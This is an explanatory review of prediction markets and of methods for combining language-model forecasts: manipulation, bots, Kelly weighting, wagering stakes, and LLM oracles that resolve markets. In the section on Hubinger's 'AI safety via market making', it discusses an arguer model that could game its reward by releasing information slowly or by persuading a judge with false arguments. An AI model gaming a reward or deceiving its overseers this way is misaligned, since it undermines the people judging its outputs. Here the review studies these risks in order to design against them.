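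How long a shock lasts may depend on its size and on how much money is in the market. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a 5-point move succeeds partly because the new price still looks plausible, whereas traders might distrust a very large jump. They expect a move of the same size to last longer in a market with much more money in it, because it would cost more to reverse and would look more like the act of someone with information. They haven't tested either idea. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, found that a poor starting price affected the outcome only in the hardest of four kinds of market, so language-model traders seem to cope with one in easier problems.

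### Hanson's case for manipulators

Robin Hanson, who designed the LMSR, argues in the blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* that prices become more accurate when traders know that someone may want to manipulate them. A manipulator trades at bad prices and so loses money, on average, to anyone with better information. The prospect of winning that money attracts informed traders and gives others a reason to do research.

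The worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose a trader can reach the correct belief of 0.3 only by doing research that costs 20. At a price of 0.5, the expected gain from trading on that belief is 8.2, so the research isn't worth its cost and the price stays wrong. If a manipulator has pushed the price to 0.8, the expected gain is 58.3. The trader then pays for the research and moves the price to 0.3, whereas without the manipulator it would have stayed at 0.5. The trader doesn't know in advance what the research will find, so it has a reason to pay for it only if it already suspects that the price is badly wrong.

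*A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a formal market model that includes a trader who wants the price to be close to some target. The other traders don't know the target, but they allow for the average push they expect, so the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target can improve average accuracy, because it raises the rewards for being informed.

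The laboratory evidence shows that manipulation can fail to do harm, but not that it improves prices. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008), traders with private information exchanged simple assets while outside observers forecast the assets' values from the prices. In one version, some traders had a stake in what the observers forecast. These traders did try to distort prices, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate.

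Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) ran laboratory markets in which well-funded manipulators, whose only aim was manipulation, made the price uninformative and misled the people who relied on it. The LMSR example shows how funding could matter. After the informed trader has spent 98.1 to bring the price down to 0.3, a manipulator can return it to 0.8 for 125.3. The informed trader's expected profit has grown, but it receives nothing until the market resolves, so it needs fresh money to respond.

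Hanson's argument is compatible with the Manifold results because they concern different situations. He accepts that an individual trade can move the price if others think the trader may know something, but his claim is about the average effect when traders expect manipulation and can prepare for it. On Manifold, the shocks were small, and traders had no warning of them and almost nothing to gain from investigating them. Rasooly and Rozzi changed the size of their later shocks because they worried that repeated identical moves would look suspicious.

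Manipulators are therefore most likely to help when traders expect them but can't predict their target, when research can reveal the truth, and when informed traders have enough money to act on it. A market of language models may lack several of these conditions. An agent that receives only a question and a price, and can't look anything up, can't respond to a larger reward by learning more.

### A few traders with most of the money

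A minority of well-informed traders can correct a wrong price if they have enough money. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trading records from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, for the month before the 2024 election. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and which way they bet was unrelated to how their home areas voted. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris.

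Kalshi and three other markets without a tight limit on stakes had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 on the presidential race. PredictIt, which limits each trader to $850 per contract, did worse, at 0.219. This fits the premise that informed traders need money to correct a price, but all these scores come from one race, so they mostly reflect how much probability each market gave to Donald Trump. In 24 House races, where the contracts attracted less than $250,000 in total, Kalshi did worse than a poll-based model.

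*Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports an analysis of 1.72 million accounts on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange, that attributed most of the price movement towards the correct outcome to 3.14% of accounts. Galanis cites a study of LMSR markets in which informed traders were a small minority, and the markets that included them forecast better.

Many markets may have no such trader. Money.bg's *Пазарите за прогнози привличат все повече инвеститори* cites a CNBC analysis which found that about 70% of Polymarket's closed markets never exceeded $10,000 in volume. Reported volume can also overstate real trading. Beyoud (2025) describes a Columbia University study, not yet peer-reviewed, which estimated that 25% of trading on Polymarket over three years was artificial, with users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts. *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’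 for institutional use* (Baird-Remba, June 2026) reported that trades in contracts on financial events still had an outsize effect on prices because trading was patchy.

### Automated traders

Programs now do much of the trading on Polymarket. BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds* cites an estimate that about 5% of wallets behave like bots and produce 75% of the volume. Money.bg reports figures from the finance professor Joshua Della Vedova showing that bots account for over 80% in markets below $10,000. According to The Edge Singapore, his method identifies bots by how often they trade, for example at least 50 times on an average active day. This doesn't show what kind of program is trading, so possibly few of these bots are language models.

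Whether bots speed up correction depends on the kind of error. Many bots look for inconsistent prices. If "yes" costs 0.45 and "no" costs 0.52, a bot can buy both for 0.97 and receive 1 whatever happens. This is arbitrage, which *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) calls a corrective force. According to Finance Magnates' *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, the same paper estimates that arbitrage earned about $40 million on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. But arbitrage only makes the two prices add up to 1, so they could settle at 0.46 and 0.54 even if the event were almost certain.

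Other bots copy information from elsewhere. Finance Magnates describes one that traded 15-minute cryptocurrency contracts whenever Polymarket lagged behind the prices on crypto exchanges. Such a bot can correct an error within moments, but only if a better price already exists elsewhere. Manifold markets recovered faster when their questions were also on Metaculus, which fits this pattern.

A third group, market makers, earns money by offering to buy and sell, like a bookmaker. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, a summary of Della Vedova's research, says that bots act more like market makers than like traders with a view on the outcome. Their offers give an informed trader someone to trade with, but the bots don't need to estimate whether the price is right.

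Research on automated trading in stock markets is divided. Galanis cites studies in which it helped prices absorb information, and another in which it reduced the effort traders put into finding information. The Manifold experiment is the closest to a direct test on prediction markets. Bots that look for mispriced contracts did much of the trading there, yet more than half of the average shock remained after 60 days. Recovery might have been slower without the bots, and bots on Polymarket and Kalshi have more to gain from correcting prices.

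Language-model traders have so far been poor at correcting prices. Wang and colleagues report an experiment in which six leading models each traded on Kalshi with $10,000 for 57 days, and all six lost between 16% and 31%. In their own test, they replayed a trading agent's past forecasts from Polymarket under different betting rules. Betting $10 whenever the agent expected a profit lost 10.7%. Spreading the same total in proportion to the gap between the agent's forecast and the price lost 55.5%. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 58 bets, but the agent seems to have been most wrong where it disagreed most with the market. It trusted its own information over the price, as the fourth premise requires, but that information was less accurate than the price.

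## Stakes that set how much each model counts

Letting past losses reduce a trader's influence, as in Begin and colleagues' market, is one safeguard against overconfident agents. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, calculated how well this works when every trader follows the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of a trader's wealth. At a price m, a trader who believes in a higher probability p bets

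(p − m) / (1 − m)

of its wealth on "yes". A trader with a lower belief bets (m − p)/m of its wealth on "no". The bet grows with the disagreement, but only a trader who is certain bets everything.

Their model has no automatic market maker. The traders bet against each other at the price where both sides buy the same number of shares, and this price equals their average belief weighted by wealth. If two traders have 50 each and believe the probability of an event is 0.9 and 0.4, the price is 0.65. The first trader bets 35.7 on "yes" and the second bets 19.2 on "no". If the event does not happen, the first trader has 14.3 left and the second has 85.7. If their beliefs about the next question are again 0.9 and 0.4, its price is 0.47.

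If a trader gives an event probability p and the market price is m, the trader's wealth is multiplied by p/m when the event happens and by (1 − p)/(1 − m) when it doesn't. Bayes' rule uses the same factors to update the probability that a particular trader is the one to believe. The price is therefore the forecast of an observer who trusted both traders equally at first and then learned from their results.

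Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed, random beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Although the beliefs never changed, the price closely followed the share of times the event had happened so far, because money moved to the traders whose beliefs were near that share.

### How fast an overconfident trader loses its weight

The same paper proves a guarantee about log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. For every trader i,

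market's total log loss ≤ trader i's total log loss + ln(1/wᵢ)

where wᵢ is the trader's share of the starting wealth. With ten equally rich traders, the market's total can exceed the best trader's by at most 2.3, however many questions they bet on. Over 50 questions that is less than 0.05 each, while always answering 0.5 costs 0.69 each. The guarantee doesn't help with shared error, because it only compares the market with its best trader.

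The guarantee also covers only the total, so an overconfident trader can still do a lot of damage partway through. Suppose two traders start with equal wealth and favour the same answer on each of ten questions, and seven of those answers are right. The overconfident trader always gives its answer a probability of 0.95, and the calibrated trader gives it 0.7. After ten questions, the calibrated trader has 96% of the money, whatever the order of the questions. But if the seven right answers come first, the overconfident trader has 89% of the money just before its first miss. An overconfident agent can therefore hold most of the weight when the hard questions begin if a run of easy ones came first.

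Cautious traders often bet only a fraction k of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to averaging one's belief with the price and then betting in full. The price therefore weights each belief by k times the trader's wealth. In the first example, if the trader with a belief of 0.4 bets a quarter of the Kelly amount and the other bets in full, the price is 0.80 instead of 0.65. An agent that always bets the full Kelly amount starts with extra weight and keeps it until it has lost enough money.

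Language-model traders may not bet as the theory assumes. Begin and colleagues' traders bet by a different rule against an LMSR market maker, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. If only some traders in a market follow the Kelly rule, one of them could take money from more accurate traders who bet badly, which would make the price less accurate.

### Why older stakes were all or nothing

A trader's wealth gives it similar influence on every question, even though a model may know a lot about medicine and little about football. Agents could instead attach a separate stake to each forecast, and the software could use the stakes as weights. Lambert, Langford and colleagues, in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, proposed a payment rule for such stakes, called weighted-score wagering, with human forecasters in mind. An agent with stake w and score s receives

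w × (s − average score of all agents, weighted by stake)

In the usual version, the score is one minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The losers' payments cover the winners' gains, and nobody can lose more than their stake. Lambert and colleagues (2014) proved in *An axiomatic characterization of wagering mechanisms* that this is essentially the only rule with a set of desirable properties. One is that an agent gains nothing by splitting its stake among several identities, which matters when a provider can start as many copies of a model as it likes.

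The rule is less useful for setting weights. If the other agents stake a total of 1, an agent that stakes w and expects to beat their average score by A has an expected payout of A × w/(w + 1). This is 0.09A for a stake of 0.1, 0.5A for a stake of 1 and 0.91A for a stake of 10. Because the expected payout rises with the stake whenever A is positive, an agent should stake as much as the rules allow whether it expects to do slightly better than the others or far better. If it expects to do worse, it should stake nothing. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that such all-or-nothing stakes are too coarse to serve as weights.

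The older rule also assumes that agents don't learn from each other. Suppose an agent believes an event has a probability of 0.5 and stakes 1. It knows the others are better informed and will stake a total of 3 if the event will happen and 1 if it won't. The formula weights the agent's gains and losses at 3/4 of its stake in the first case and 1/2 in the second. Doing well is worth more when the event happens, so the agent maximizes its expected payout by reporting 0.6 instead of 0.5. Lambert and colleagues show that this bias disappears as each agent's share of the total stake shrinks, but a group of language models may have only three or four members.

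### A stake proportional to the expected advantage

Luo and colleagues call their replacement WALLA. It pays each agent

w × (s − b − c × w)

where b is a baseline calculated only from the other agents' forecasts and stakes, and c is a constant that the operator chooses. The group forecast is the average of the agents' forecasts weighted by stake.

An agent's own forecast now affects only s. Because the score is proper, the agent does best to report its true belief, whatever the others do and however much it stakes. In the example above, it would report 0.5, or 0.7 if seeing the others' forecasts changed its belief to 0.7. WALLA therefore rewards honest reporting but not independent thinking, since an agent that sincerely adopts a peer's mistake still does best to report it. The models in Luo and colleagues' experiments couldn't adopt each other's mistakes this way because they didn't read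 each other's answers.

The term c × w makes large stakes increasingly expensive. An agent that expects to beat the baseline by A has an expected payout of wA − cw², which is highest at

w = A / (2c)

With c = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an agent's best stake equals its expected advantage over the baseline. An agent with an expected advantage of 0.2 stakes 0.2, and an agent with a negative expected advantage stakes nothing, so it has no influence on the forecast.

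The baseline is the stake-weighted average of the other agents' scores in WALLA I, and the score of their stake-weighted average forecast in WALLA II. WALLA I lets an uninformed agent profit without risk. If two agents with equal stakes forecast 0 and 1, their average score is 0.5 whatever happens, so a third agent can report 0.5, score 0.75 and profit. WALLA II prevents this because the average forecast of the other two also scores 0.75. But under WALLA II, an agent can gain when a rival's forecast improves. In both versions the payouts don't add up to zero, so the operator may have to pay up to 0.5 per question when c is 0.5.

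### How the stakes did in tests

The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all from 2024: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Aloe (a medical model) and BioMistral (a biomedical one). Each model kept its original weights. A small added network read the model's internal activations after the question and set a stake between 0 and 1. The researchers trained this network to predict the stake that would have been best, which an agent can work out from its own payout. No agent needs access to another's activations, documents or forecasts.

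Luo and colleagues compared WALLA with seven other ways of weighting the models. SelfCertainty gives more weight to models that concentrate their probability on one answer, and PackLLM gives more weight to models that predict the prompt text better. RouteLLM trains a central program to set the weights based on the text of the question and any documents. StackedGen trains a central network that takes the activations of all the models as input. Two other routers did about as well as RouteLLM or worse.

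The table shows the percentage of correct answers. In the first column, four copies of Aloe answered yes-or-no biomedical questions from PubMedQA, and one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. In the last column, the four different models answered questions of the same kind. One model received the relevant abstract and another received an unrelated abstract. The other columns show results on multiple-choice tests of medicine (MedMCQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school science (ARC-Challenge), for which the models received no extra documents.

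| Method | Aloe copies | MedMCQA | MMLU | ARC | Four models, two abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | – | 79.8 | 87.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Equal weights | 71.7 | 76.5 | 85.2 | 87.4 | 74.6 |
| SelfCertainty | 79.2 | 74.4 | 86.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 |
| PackLLM | 85.2 | 79.0 | 84.9 | 86.3 | 77.0 |
| RouteLLM | 87.5 | 81.7 | 86.9 | 90.6 | 77.9 |
| StackedGen | 87.8 | 82.7 | 87.1 | 90.4 | 84.4 |
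| WALLA I | 87.0 | 81.2 | 86.8 | 89.9 | 81.2 |
| WALLA I, calibrated models | – | 82.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.2 |

WALLA beat equal weights in every column. Its clearest success was with the copies of Aloe. A single copy scored 63.1% without the abstract and 87.6% with it, and the stakes gave the informed copy enough weight for the group to recover nearly all of that difference. On MMLU and ARC, the group did no better than Gemma 2 alone.

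Luo and colleagues slightly overstate WALLA's results when they write that it matches the centralised methods. StackedGen was ahead by 1.5 points on MedMCQA and by 3.2 points in the last column, and both gaps are larger than the margins of error. WALLA overtook StackedGen in the last column only after the researchers also trained the models to give better-calibrated forecasts, which they did not do for the comparison methods.

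Another test used BayesX, a set of invented forecasting questions in which the informed agent sounds the least certain. Without evidence, an agent should forecast 0.1 or 0.9, but the evidence moves the correct forecast towards 0.5. With four copies of Gemma 2, only one of which had the evidence, SelfCertainty missed the correct probability by an average of 44 percentage points, equal weights by 33, and WALLA by 9.

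With 12 copies, WALLA's error on these questions rose to 24 points, compared with 8 for StackedGen. A likely reason is that the uninformed agents kept staking small amounts. If the informed agent stakes 0.3 and each of the others stakes 0.02, the informed agent has 83% of the weight in a group of four but only 58% in a group of 12.

The training method encourages such leftover stakes. If an agent beats the baseline by 0.4 half the time and trails it by 0.4 the other half, its expected advantage is zero and it should stake nothing. But in hindsight its best stake is 0.4 when it beats the baseline and 0 when it trails, so a network that learns the average of the two will stake 0.2 and lose 0.02 per question on average. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method pushes stakes towards zero less strongly than the payouts would, and say that this keeps agents participating. On MedMCQA, BioMistral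 and Gemma 2 kept staking and lost on average, though they could have avoided the loss by staking nothing.

### An overconfident agent

A stake reflects the advantage an agent expects, which may differ from its actual advantage. Luo and colleagues note that overconfident models underestimate their own uncertainty and may stake too much.

Suppose that c is 0.5 and the true probability of an event is 0.3. Two agents forecast 0.3 and stake 0.1 each. A third forecasts 0.95, wrongly expects an advantage of 0.3 and therefore stakes 0.3. The group forecast is

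(0.3 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.69

With equal weights, it would be 0.52. The stakes almost double the group's error because the most mistaken agent has 60% of the weight. Raising c would not change this, since it shrinks every stake in the same proportion. Capping stakes at 0.15 would help by bringing the forecast to 0.58, but the cap would also limit an agent that is confident because it alone has the relevant document.

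The overconfident agent loses 0.29 if the event doesn't happen and gains 0.10 if it does. On average it loses 0.17 per question of this kind, which gives it an incentive to stake less or improve its calibration. When the researchers calibrated only Gemma 2, its average loss on MedMCQA roughly halved, but the change on MMLU was too small to distinguish from chance.

The agent loses nothing until the outcome is known, and by then someone may already have acted on the forecast of 0.69. WALLA's agents each report once, so nobody can respond to a mistaken stake the way traders can bet against a wrong price.

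On a one-off question, the penalty comes too late to improve the answer. The stakes help only if the agents have already answered similar questions and learned where they do well. Slow resolution causes the same problem, since an agent that forecasts 40 questions before the first one resolves can overstake on all 40. The Kelly market has this weakness too, because its guarantee assumes each bet settles before the next one is placed.

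A Kelly trader that loses money has less influence afterwards, whether or not it learns from the loss. By contrast, a loss under WALLA lowers the agent's next stake only if its network adjusts or the operator limits its budget. The networks had many chances to adjust in the experiments, because answers were available immediately and even the smallest training set, for BayesX, had about 8,000 questions. A group that resolved one real question a day would need almost 22 years to collect as many, though fewer might be enough.

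### Stakes from models without training

Many developers use commercial models whose activations they can't read, so they would have to prompt the model for a stake. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) tried this by having Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max predict whether six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly, and stake between 1 and 100,000 fictional coins on each prediction.

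| Stake in coins | Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

The models' predictions were more accurate when they staked more, but part of this pattern comes from the experiment's design. The models learned the results after each of four rounds, and their accuracy rose from 75% in the first round to 87% in the last. Their average wealth grew from 1 million coins to 4.3 million by the start of the last round, so they could also stake more. Stakes and accuracy would have risen together even if the models had spread their coins evenly within each round. Three of the six models were right at least 95% of the time, so the task was also fairly easy.

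*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on Kalshi questions about real events and found all of them overconfident. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, the best calibrated, and 39.5 points for GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning. GPT-5.2 was about as accurate as the other models, so stakes based on its stated confidence would have given it more weight than its accuracy justified.

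In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), agents based on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok bet on the tournament's 104 matches. They mostly picked the same winners but staked very different amounts, and their returns ranged from a loss of 18.1% for Claude to a gain of 10.3% for Grok. All four were underconfident about their top picks, so stakes can be badly set even when models are not overconfident. Gemini staked the most, $8,660 over 103 bets, and had the worst Brier score of the four, so weighting the models by stake would have given the most weight to the least accurate forecaster.

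## Systems that combine debate with a market

The agents in the WALLA experiments never read each other's reasons, and debating agents lose nothing when they are wrong. Some designs combine debate with a market. In one kind, agents exchange arguments and a price represents the state of their discussion. In another, a group of models, which may debate, decides the outcome of a market's question, which determines which traders get paid.

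### Arguing about a price

*AI safety via market making* (Evan Hubinger, 2020) adapts the debate proposal of Irving and colleagues. It uses a human judge and two models, here called the predictor and the arguer. The predictor forecasts what the judge will believe about a question at the end of the discussion. The arguer then writes an argument meant to move the judge as far as possible from that forecast. The predictor reads the argument and forecasts again, and the two models repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing or the rounds run out. The judge then reads all the arguments and states a final belief.

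Training rewards the predictor for forecasts close to the judge's final belief, and it rewards the arguer for the size of each change in the forecast. After training, the developer discards the arguer and uses only the predictor. If training works, the predictor answers a new question with the belief the judge would reach after reading every relevant argument.

The forecast acts as a price. Hubinger imagines a trader whose purchases are too small to move the price, but who can change the probability of the event itself. With a budget B and a price p, a trader who can raise the probability to p′ buys "yes" shares and expects to gain

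B × (p′ − p) / p

A trader with budget B who can lower the probability from the current price p to p′ buys "no" shares and expects to gain B × (p − p′) / (1 − p). With a budget of 30 and a price of 0.6, the expected gain is 10 from raising the probability to 0.8 and 22.5 from lowering it to 0.3. In the proposal, the event is the judge's agreement, and arguments change its probability. Because a trader can profit from moving the probability in either direction, a stable price suggests that no remaining argument would move the judge much.

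One wrong argument can move this price, but the arguer can then earn a second reward by refuting it. Hubinger adds a form of cross-examination to help with this. Each argument comes with a copy of the arguer from the time it was made, and later versions of the arguer can question that copy or inspect its internals. If these later versions reliably expose lies, the predictor learns that lies won't affect the judge's final belief, so lies stop moving the price.

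The arguer must also care only about its current step, a property called myopia. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and there are three arguments on each side, where each argument for "yes" doubles the odds and each argument against halves them. A myopic arguer presents all three arguments for "yes" together, which moves the forecast to 0.89, and then all three against, which returns it to 0.5, for a total movement of 0.78. An arguer that plans ahead can earn more by releasing its information slowly. If it alternates single arguments for and against, the forecast moves between 0.5 and 0.67 six times, for a total of 1.0.

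Even with myopic models, the price tracks the judge's opinion rather than the truth. Hubinger accepts that false arguments might convince the judge more than true ones. A comment on the post illustrates another problem with the task of adding up a long list, where each argument can cite only two numbers and their sum. In ordinary debate, the two sides can narrow their dispute to half the list, then a quarter, and settle the sum of 1,000 numbers in about ten steps. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the arguer needs about 1,000 arguments.

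Hubinger replied that an argument could cite the predictor's own answers for the two halves. This works if those answers are right, but wrong answers can also support each other. If the predictor answers that 8 − 5 = 2 and that 2 + 5 = 8, an argument can cite either answer as proof of the other.

### A test with two copies of one model

*Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that open models could play both roles, but did not implement the training or test whether the method works. A team that included Begin then tested a simplified version on 16 models. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human judge and the training, and its agents have no money or stakes.

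Two copies of the same model take the two roles. The predictor states a claim, for example that an action was morally wrong, and gives its reasons and a probability. The arguer reads this and writes one sentence to raise or lower the probability as much as it can, without making up information. The predictor then judges again, considering the arguments so far. The exchange stops after ten judgments, or earlier if the last three lie within 0.2 of each other. Judgments of 0.60, 0.52 and 0.44 meet this loose condition, although they are still falling and the answer has just changed from "yes" to "no".

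The posted probability is the predictor's current opinion, because there is no judge whose final belief it could forecast. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the predictor's first judgment to its last. The tests cover misconceptions (TruthfulQA), everyday dilemmas (Scruples), common-sense knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0), and two kinds of moral judgment (both from ETHICS).

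| Models | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, common sense | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 GPT models | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| 7 Qwen3 models | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| 4 Llama 3 models | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Gho and colleagues report an average change of −1.0 for the GPT models on the justice test, which appears to leave out GPT-4.1 nano's gain. The "up to 10%" gain in their abstract matches Qwen's average on the same test. Individual results ranged from a gain of 20.1 points to a loss of 3.5, and accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Llama's gain on TruthfulQA comes mostly from its 70B model, which improved by 17 points, while the other three Llama models improved by an average of one point.

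Comparing the final judgment with the baseline does not show whether the gains came from the market or from extra computation. The first judgment takes one model call, while the last may follow nine further judgments and nine arguments. A fair control would let the same model revise alone for as many calls, or average ten separate first judgments. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, solo revision improved GPT-4o's group answers as much as debate did. Gho and colleagues suggest that Qwen gained most because its training emphasised step-by-step reasoning. If so, Qwen might also have gained from more reasoning without an arguer.

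The arguer's instructions also favour arguments against whatever the predictor believes. When the predictor's forecast is 0.1, an argument can raise it by up to 0.9 but lower it by only 0.1. If the predictor usually starts out confident and right, most arguments will therefore support the wrong answer. The net gains suggest that the predictors often resisted such arguments, but don't show how often the predictors were misled. A gain of five points could come from six useful changes and one harmful one per 100 questions, or from fifteen useful changes and ten harmful ones.

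Gho and colleagues also write that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They give no table for this comparison, and they say debate sometimes produced larger gains over its own baseline. They did not test a deliberately deceptive arguer.

### Deciding how a question turned out

Hubinger's market settles on the judge's final belief, so if the judge is fooled, the market rewards the wrong forecast. Ordinary prediction markets depend on a similar decision, called the resolution. Polymarket settles its questions through a service called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, and the proposal stands if nobody challenges it in time. A challenge can lead to a vote among holders of UMA's token.

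These votes can be contentious even when the facts are public. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market with over $200 million in trading on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit. The final decision was "no", and some traders complained that a few token holders had too much power. UMA's co-founder rejected claims of manipulation.

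Language models could make such decisions faster and more cheaply. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), a Yale thesis, tested three models on 1,189 questions from KalshiBench, a public set of questions from the Kalshi exchange. It used only questions that closed in May 2025 or later, to reduce the chance that the models remembered the outcomes. The official outcome was "no" for 59% of the questions.

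The agents were GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, although the thesis's results tables label the first one GPT-4o. For each question, all three received the same set of up to ten sources from a search engine, all published no later than a day after the resolution date. In one system, they answered separately and voted. In the other, each agent answered, read the other two agents' answers and reasoning, and answered once more before the vote.

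| Agent or group | Working alone | First answer in deliberation | Answer after reading peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 82.34% | 75.19% | 74.35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.42% | 76.20% | 76.70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.24% | 76.20% | 76.37% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% | – | 76.11% |

The middle column is each agent's final score minus the net effect of its changed answers. Weighting the separate votes by stated confidence raised the group's accuracy to 83.43%, the best result. That is about 12 more correct answers than DeepSeek-V3 gave alone. Kota calls this improvement statistically significant, but the tests in the thesis compare only the group methods with each other.

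Voting added little because the agents' errors were correlated (0.53 to 0.69). With independent errors, three agents of this accuracy would reach about 91% by majority vote. Some shared errors came from the shared sources. When asked whether Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, all three agents wrongly answered "no", and none of the ten sources mentioned him. Others came from interpreting the same facts in the same way. Sources on a budget bill implied Medicaid cuts above the required $800 billion, but all the agents answered "no" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

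### Why deliberation scored lower

Kota attributes the loss in deliberation to confident but wrong agents persuading agents that were right, but the counts don't support this explanation. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed after the agents read each other's reasoning. Forty-five of those changes were harmful and 43 were useful, a net loss of two right answers.

Deliberation got about 81 fewer questions right than the separate vote. Even if every harmful change had made a group decision wrong and no useful change had corrected one, the changes would explain only 45 of those 81. As the table shows, the agents in the deliberating system were already five to seven points less accurate in their first answers, before any contact with peers.

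The prompts may account for this. The deliberating agents' first prompt included an instruction to rely only on the evidence provided, which the prompt for separate answers lacked. That instruction may have made the deliberating agents more likely to answer "no" when sources did not confirm an event, though the thesis doesn't test this. A vote on the deliberating agents' own first answers would have shown how much the exchange itself added or removed.

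The second prompt probably limited the number of changes, because it told agents to switch only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning or evidence they had overlooked. At most 16% of answers changed on the 187 questions where the agents initially disagreed. GPT-5 nano made 26 harmful changes and 16 useful ones, while DeepSeek-V3 made three harmful changes and nine useful ones. Kota suggests that the changes hurt GPT-5 nano most because its errors were the least like the other agents', so two similar agents could outnumber it when it was right. GPT-5 nano made so few changes that the difference between its harmful and useful totals could be due to chance.

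Deliberation outperformed the confidence-weighted vote in two of the 16 subject categories. On 50 questions about companies, deliberation scored 68% and the vote scored 58%, a difference of five questions.

### Passing uncertain cases to people

Kota proposes that software settle a market automatically only if the three separate answers agree and their average confidence is high, with the median confidence, 0.91, as the cutoff. Human arbitrators would settle all other cases. Converting the percentages into counts shows where the vote's 203 errors lie.

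| Separate answers | Questions | Correct | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Disagreement is a useful warning, but more than half of the errors occur where all three agents agree. Escalating only split votes would let 114 wrong resolutions through. Adding the confidence requirement cuts this to 12 but sends 53% of the questions to people. By comparison, Kota reports that traders dispute only about 1.5% of proposals made through UMA.

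The 97.87% is probably too high for new questions, because Kota chose the dividing line and measured its accuracy on the same data. The test also involved no human arbitrators. If arbitrators resolved 95% of the escalated cases correctly, the whole system would be right about 96% of the time, but people given the same incomplete sources might do much worse.

The rule should use the answers the agents gave before reading each other's. Deliberation led the agents to agree on 58 questions they had first disputed, and 25 of those unanimous answers were wrong. A rule based only on split votes after deliberation would have missed all 25.

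Models may also help with cases that already go to a vote. Wen and colleagues gave five models with web search 259 disputed Polymarket questions and took each model's majority answer from three runs. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the official outcome in 89.58% of cases, Qwen Max in 89.19% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 88.03%, while two versions of GPT-4o matched it in 78.38% and 71.43%. These figures measure agreement with the official outcome, so a model that repeats a mistaken decision counts as right. The researchers told the models to use only information available before the vote, but their searches may still have returned later reports of the outcome.

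Asking one model the same question several times is a weak way to find the cases that need a person. Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 249 of the 259 questions, but its answer differed from the official outcome on 28, so at least 18 of those 28 answers were the same in every run. Wen and colleagues also asked four models to predict, from a market's rules alone, whether it would later be disputed. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

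### What a wrong resolution does to later forecasts

A wrong resolution pays the traders who were wrong and, if wealth also serves as weight, gives them more influence over later questions. In the earlier example, two Kelly traders had 50 each and gave an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4. When the event did not happen, a correct resolution left the second trader with most of the money and brought the next price to 0.47. If the market wrongly resolves to "yes", the first trader has 69.2, the second has 30.8, and the next price is 0.75.

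Later correct resolutions can reduce the damage. If the next event doesn't happen either and its market resolves correctly, the first trader's share of the money falls to 27%. Without the earlier mistake, it would have been 3%.

Repeated mistakes in one direction are harder to recover from. Suppose half of all events happen, but the agents that resolve the markets miss a fifth of the events that happen because their sources are incomplete. Only 40% of markets would resolve to "yes". In a market like the one Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated, the price would then move towards 0.4 instead of 0.5. Traders would earn money by predicting the agents' mistakes, and those who predicted the events accurately would lose influence.

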